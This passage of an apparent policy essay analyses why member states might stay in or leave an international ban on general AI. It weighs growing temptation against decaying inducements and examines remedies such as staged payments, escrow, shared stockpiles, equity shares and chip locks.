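It also leaves out foresight, which can make a member leave much sooner. Suppose the member expects the ban to disperse its engineers and chips, so that it has to leave now or never. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the growth rates in the first row, the present value of the inducement is 137 and that of the temptation is 500. The member would leave at once, although the inducement is currently worth twice as much per year. If the temptation grew by only 5 percent a year, its present value would be 91 and the member would stay. Other governments can make the same calculation. If they expect a member to leave in year ten, they may start preparing in year eight, which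 gives that member a reason to leave sooner.

### Does the temptation grow?

Cheaper technology is the most obvious reason to expect growth. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

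This is the price of using a given capability while many companies compete to sell it, not the cost of building general AI in secret. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology remove it. A ban would leave fewer new capabilities to compete over, so the price would probably fall more slowly.

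Other ways of measuring the price give much smaller declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices adjusted for quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models process more text to reach an answer. Zhu's estimate is fragile, moving by 0.49 log points a year if the index excludes benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

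A government planning a breakout would care more about the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, which Scher and colleagues estimate falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips for an unmonitored cluster would have to drop to a single chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A smooth growth rate of 10 percent is therefore a simplification. Under a ban on research, the temptation might barely change for years, then rise sharply after one secret discovery.

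Lower costs also affect some states more than others. Suppose general AI is worth 100 to any state that builds it. A rich state that could build it for 20 would gain 80, and even free construction would raise that only to 100. A state that had to spend 120 would lose 20 by building it, but if its cost fell by two-thirds to 40, it would gain 60. So falling costs probably matter more because they give additional states a reason to build general AI than because they further tempt the United States and China, which can already afford the attempt.

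The temptation could also shrink, as it did when peaceful nuclear explosions turned out to be nearly worthless. New evidence that general AI is uncontrollable would shrink it, but evidence that somebody had solved the control problem would increase it, and research on that problem is one of the main purposes of the ban. The first premise is likely to hold over several decades, though nobody can estimate the rate.

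### Does the inducement lose value?

#### Benefits that nobody can take back

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described one kind of loss in a theory of foreign investment called the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. After building the mine, the company cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes or seize the property, and local people may by then have learned to run the mine.

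The provider of benefits under an AI ban is in the same position as the company. It can insist on restraint in return before it delivers a chip factory, a power grid or a training programme. After delivery, the recipient has the asset, and only future deliveries give the recipient a reason to comply.

Governments did use this power. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. But these firms accounted for only 4.4 percent of the book value of foreign-owned firms in the countries concerned. Most governments left most companies alone, even though no court could have made them.

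The type of industry seems to explain part of this. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that their bargains with host governments had no built-in tendency to decay, unlike those in mining and oil. Where technology kept changing and production was spreading across borders, the companies lost bargaining power very slowly and sometimes gained it. Power was more likely to shift to the host government where the technology was mature.

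AI today looks like Kobrin's fast-changing industries, in which a recipient always wants the next version. A ban that stopped the development of better general models and chips would push the industry towards maturity, and recipients would have less to wait for. Research restrictions that slow the growth of the temptation to leave would therefore also weaken the inducement over time. Members could reduce this effect by allowing faster progress in narrow tools, such as those for drug discovery, where a steady supply of new products would give recipients a reason to stay.

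#### Benefits that reach outsiders

An inducement also weakens when states can get the same thing without joining. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less. If developers outside the ban kept up that pace while members' models stopped improving, a free model on a home computer could soon match what members offered as a reward.

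Falling prices have the same effect. Suppose members get free use of a model that an outsider would have to pay $1 billion a year to use. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the outsider would then pay $77 million, so free use is worth no more than that to a member. At Zhu's rate it would still be worth about $480 million, and if the price per task had stopped falling, it would keep its full value. These figures assume that someone will sell to outsiders. A ban that controlled hardware and remote access could prevent many of those sales, but members can also give the benefit away by policy, as nuclear suppliers did when they exempted India.

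The second premise therefore holds for only some inducements. Access to a fixed model is likely to lose value quickly. A security guarantee or access to a large export market may keep its value for decades, or gain value if the region becomes more dangerous or the market grows.

### Providers change course, and members can leave

The third premise has the strongest evidence, including the American exit from the Iran deal and repeated changes to American chip export rules. Dennis and colleagues list the provider's other geopolitical goals among the main constraints on benefit sharing, and these goals can change with every election.

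Even a fairly reliable provider may not last as long as a ban has to. If a provider has a 5 percent chance each year of stopping for good, the chance that it is still supplying after 30 years is only 21 percent. A successful ban may make this worse, because legislators who have seen no AI disaster for 20 years could reasonably ask what the payments are for. Providers can also become less willing to pay when the recipient is weak, as when cash payments break down because a laggard has fallen too far behind to be a threat.

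The fourth premise is close to certain for any state that no coalition could coerce, because such a state can withdraw even from a treaty with no end date, or cheat without withdrawing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia later announced that it would no longer observe the treaty either.

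### When dependence grows

The best argument against decay is that recipients can come to need an inducement more over time. Eden and colleagues cite a 1979 study of the Mexican car industry by Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe, which found that the government's position was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market. After entry, the carmakers gained bargaining power as local suppliers and dealers came to rely on them and the government sought further technology. Thomas and Worrall note that these local businesses became a powerful lobby for the carmakers.

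Allies abroad and at home also mattered when Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971. Kennecott, an American company that had cultivated such allies, received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic alliances and received nothing. Chile still took both companies' mines, so Kennecott's alliances reduced its losses but did not preserve the bargain.

Permitted AI could create similar constituencies. A country whose hospitals, banks and tax office had run on supplied computing for 15 years would suffer far more from a cut-off than it would have in the first year. Its software companies would lobby for compliance because their businesses depended on the supply. In the worked example, if growing dependence raised the inducement's value by 10 percent a year instead of 3, the temptation would never grow to match it.

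The research restrictions also help by slowing the temptation's growth. If they cut it from 10 percent to 5 percent, the crossing moves from year 10.5 to year 36, even if dependence adds nothing. That might give researchers enough time to learn how to control general AI, which would make the ban unnecessary.

Relying on dependence alone is risky. A government that notices its dependence may look for another supplier, as China did with chips. The people who depend on tool AI may also have little influence over a secret military project, and may not know that it exists. The provider's companies also come to depend on the sales. After 15 years they would lobby their own government against a cut-off, which makes the threat of one less believable.

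Dependence seems most likely to work on small and middle-sized states that cannot make their own chips. It is unlikely to work on China or the United States, because each would see heavy reliance on the other as a danger and try to reduce it.

### Remedies

#### Delivery in instalments

If a recipient can't be made to return a benefit, the provider can hold some of it back. Thomas and Worrall model a company and a host government with no outside court to enforce their contract. The government can seize the output in any year, but the company will then never invest again. They find that the company should invest little at first and more over time, while the government waits for most of its share. As the larger payments approach, the government has more to lose by seizing the output, so the company can safely invest more.

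Suppose a provider has 100 to spend over ten years. If it pays 10 a year, half is still to come after five years. If it instead pays 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, the total is the same, but three-quarters is still to come at that point. Imperial Oil did something similar when it resumed a Canadian tar sands project in six stages after cancelling it in 1981. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

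Instalments work poorly if they end, because the recipient has no reason to comply after the last one. An indefinite ban would need payments that rise and then continue at a steady level. The recipient must also accept little at first and trust a later government of the provider to make the largest payments. Instalments meant to guard against bad faith by the recipient therefore leave it more exposed to bad faith by the provider.

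The provider should withdraw benefits in steps too. A 1962 American law required the president to suspend aid to governments that seized American property without compensation. The United States used the law once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the rest, because it had no more aid to lose.

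#### Escrow

A provider can protect recipients against the risk that its later governments stop paying by placing several years of payments with a neutral party, which releases them as long as inspectors certify compliance. If a member receives 10 a year and the account holds five years of payments, the member still has a reason to comply if the provider leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, those five payments are worth about 37, compared with 90 for payments that never end.

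With escrow, someone has to decide whether the member has complied, and the provider and recipient may disagree about that too. The state that holds the money could also come under pressure to freeze it. Escrow works for cash and stored goods, but not for a promise of military protection or software that needs constant updates.

Hardware can serve as security for the recipient's promise to stay in the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left. The United States and China could also install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's declared chip clusters. The switches would make it harder to break out openly, but they would not affect undeclared chips. They would also let each side cripple the other's economy during an unrelated crisis, which might be reason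 enough for both to refuse them.

#### Several providers

A member that depends on one supplier government can lose its benefits if an election there changes policy. If each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of stopping each year, the chance that at least one is still supplying after 30 years is 21 percent with one supplier, 38 percent with two, and 52 percent with three.

Few AI providers are independent, because most rely on the same chip designers and factories. Having several providers also makes it harder to punish a member that breaks the ban. If one provider keeps selling to that member, the others lose business by stopping and achieve little. Members would need a common rule that required every provider to stop selling once a breach was found, but not before. Under the MIRI draft, a council on which the United States and China each have a veto would make that finding,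 so the rule would protect them and their friends better than anyone else.

#### An international stockpile

The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material for power-station fuel, at a plant in Kazakhstan to reassure countries that buy nuclear fuel abroad. The reserve opened in October 2019 and, according to the IAEA, holds enough to power a large city for three years. A country can buy from it only when it can get fuel no other way. Under the IAEA's rules, the buyer must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force and be complying with it, and sales must not distort the commercial market.

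NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that donors gave $150 million, enough for an estimated 20 years of operation. The donors included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation. Because the money and the uranium are already in place, no single donor can stop supply by changing its policy. Russia keeps a separate reserve at Angarsk.

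No country had requested fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That could mean that the guarantee reassures countries, or only that the ordinary market has not failed. The bank also leaves countries free to develop their own fuel production. It is therefore insurance for states that accept inspection, but weak evidence that a stockpile can induce restraint.

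Chips would be harder to stockpile than uranium, which keeps for decades, because they go out of date, although a ban on better designs would slow this. At 2025 prices, the fuel bank's whole budget would buy about 4,800 H100s. That is very few for a country's hospitals and businesses, but enough to complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half days, so a stockpile large enough to replace a lost supplier would need its own guards and inspectors. A reserve of computing time in several monitored data centres would probably be safer, since members could use it without taking possession of the chips.

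#### Equity shares

Dennis and colleagues include equity in AI companies among the ways to share financial proceeds. Dividends can grow with the industry, while a fixed payment falls behind. Shares would also make a recipient's finance ministry care about the industry's health. Members could transfer ownership slowly to stop a recipient from selling its shares and leaving. The Andean Pact, a group of South American countries, offers a rough precedent. It once required new foreign firms to sell 51 percent of their ownership to local investors over 15 to 20 years.

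The provider's government could still freeze the shares, and companies limited to tool AI might pay small dividends. If investors believed that general AI would make these companies far more valuable, every government that owned shares would also stand to gain from lifting the ban. Shares in companies that make medicines or run permitted computing would carry less of this risk than shares in former frontier developers.

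#### Scheduled renegotiation

The MIRI draft calls for a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues say that even this may be too slow. Regular reviews let members adjust an inducement before it falls behind the temptation, but the adjustments can still be expensive. In the worked example, after three years the inducement is worth 10.9 and the temptation 6.7. Restoring the original ratio of two to one would require a 22 percent increase in the inducement, to 13.3. After 30 years of such increases, providers would be paying 174 a year, compared with 24 without them.

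Reviews also give each recipient a regular chance to threaten to leave unless it gets more. A fixed formula, like the sealskin shares, would reduce these opportunities. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* draws a similar lesson from mining and oil contracts. International agreements now protect investors from forced renegotiation, so governments have to provide for future events in the original contract. But Thomas and Worrall pointed out that an international investment tribunal could not ultimately make a host country pay more than it was willing to. A formula also can't account for a discovery that suddenly doubles the temptation to leave, so an AI ban would probably need both a formula and an emergency review.

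#### Obligations that survive withdrawal

The MIRI draft's exit terms directly address the fourth premise, because a state that leaves is still not free to build what the ban prohibits. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for requiring a state to disarm when it leaves.

They also mention a multilateral form of the offline licensing described earlier, in which several members would have to keep approving the locks on each new chip. If a state withdrew, the others could stop its chips without its cooperation. But the more a state stands to lose by leaving, the more carefully it will think before joining, so these obligations suit states that have few chips when they sign or that already trust the council. Members could also phase the obligations in by requiring locks only on a new member's later chips.

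### A provider beyond punishment

All of these remedies assume that somebody can still make the provider worse off, or at least stop it from taking back what it has handed over. A provider that secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it might make both impossible. It might be able to disable the locks on its chips, and have weapons that made sanctions or strikes against it pointless. It would then lose nothing each year by breaking the agreement, so even a small gain would be enough reason to break it.

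Recipients can foresee this, which weakens the provider's promises long before it happens. As with the risk of a policy change in chip supply, even a 3 percent yearly chance that the provider will reach such a position and stop paying cuts the inducement's future value from 9 times its yearly value to 6.9 times. A member that complies fully and receives every payment on time may therefore still have good reason to prepare its own programme.

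A state that strongly distrusts the leader could ask for payment in advance, since the leader cannot later undo years of better health care or easily recover money already spent. But once the state has been paid in full, it has no material reason to keep its own promise. Instalments would preserve that reason but leave the state exposed if the leader stops paying, so no schedule can fully protect both sides. Such a state would do better to use its bargaining power to get inspectors into the leader's data centres than to ask for a larger payment, because inspection can expose a violation while the leader is still weak enough to be stopped.
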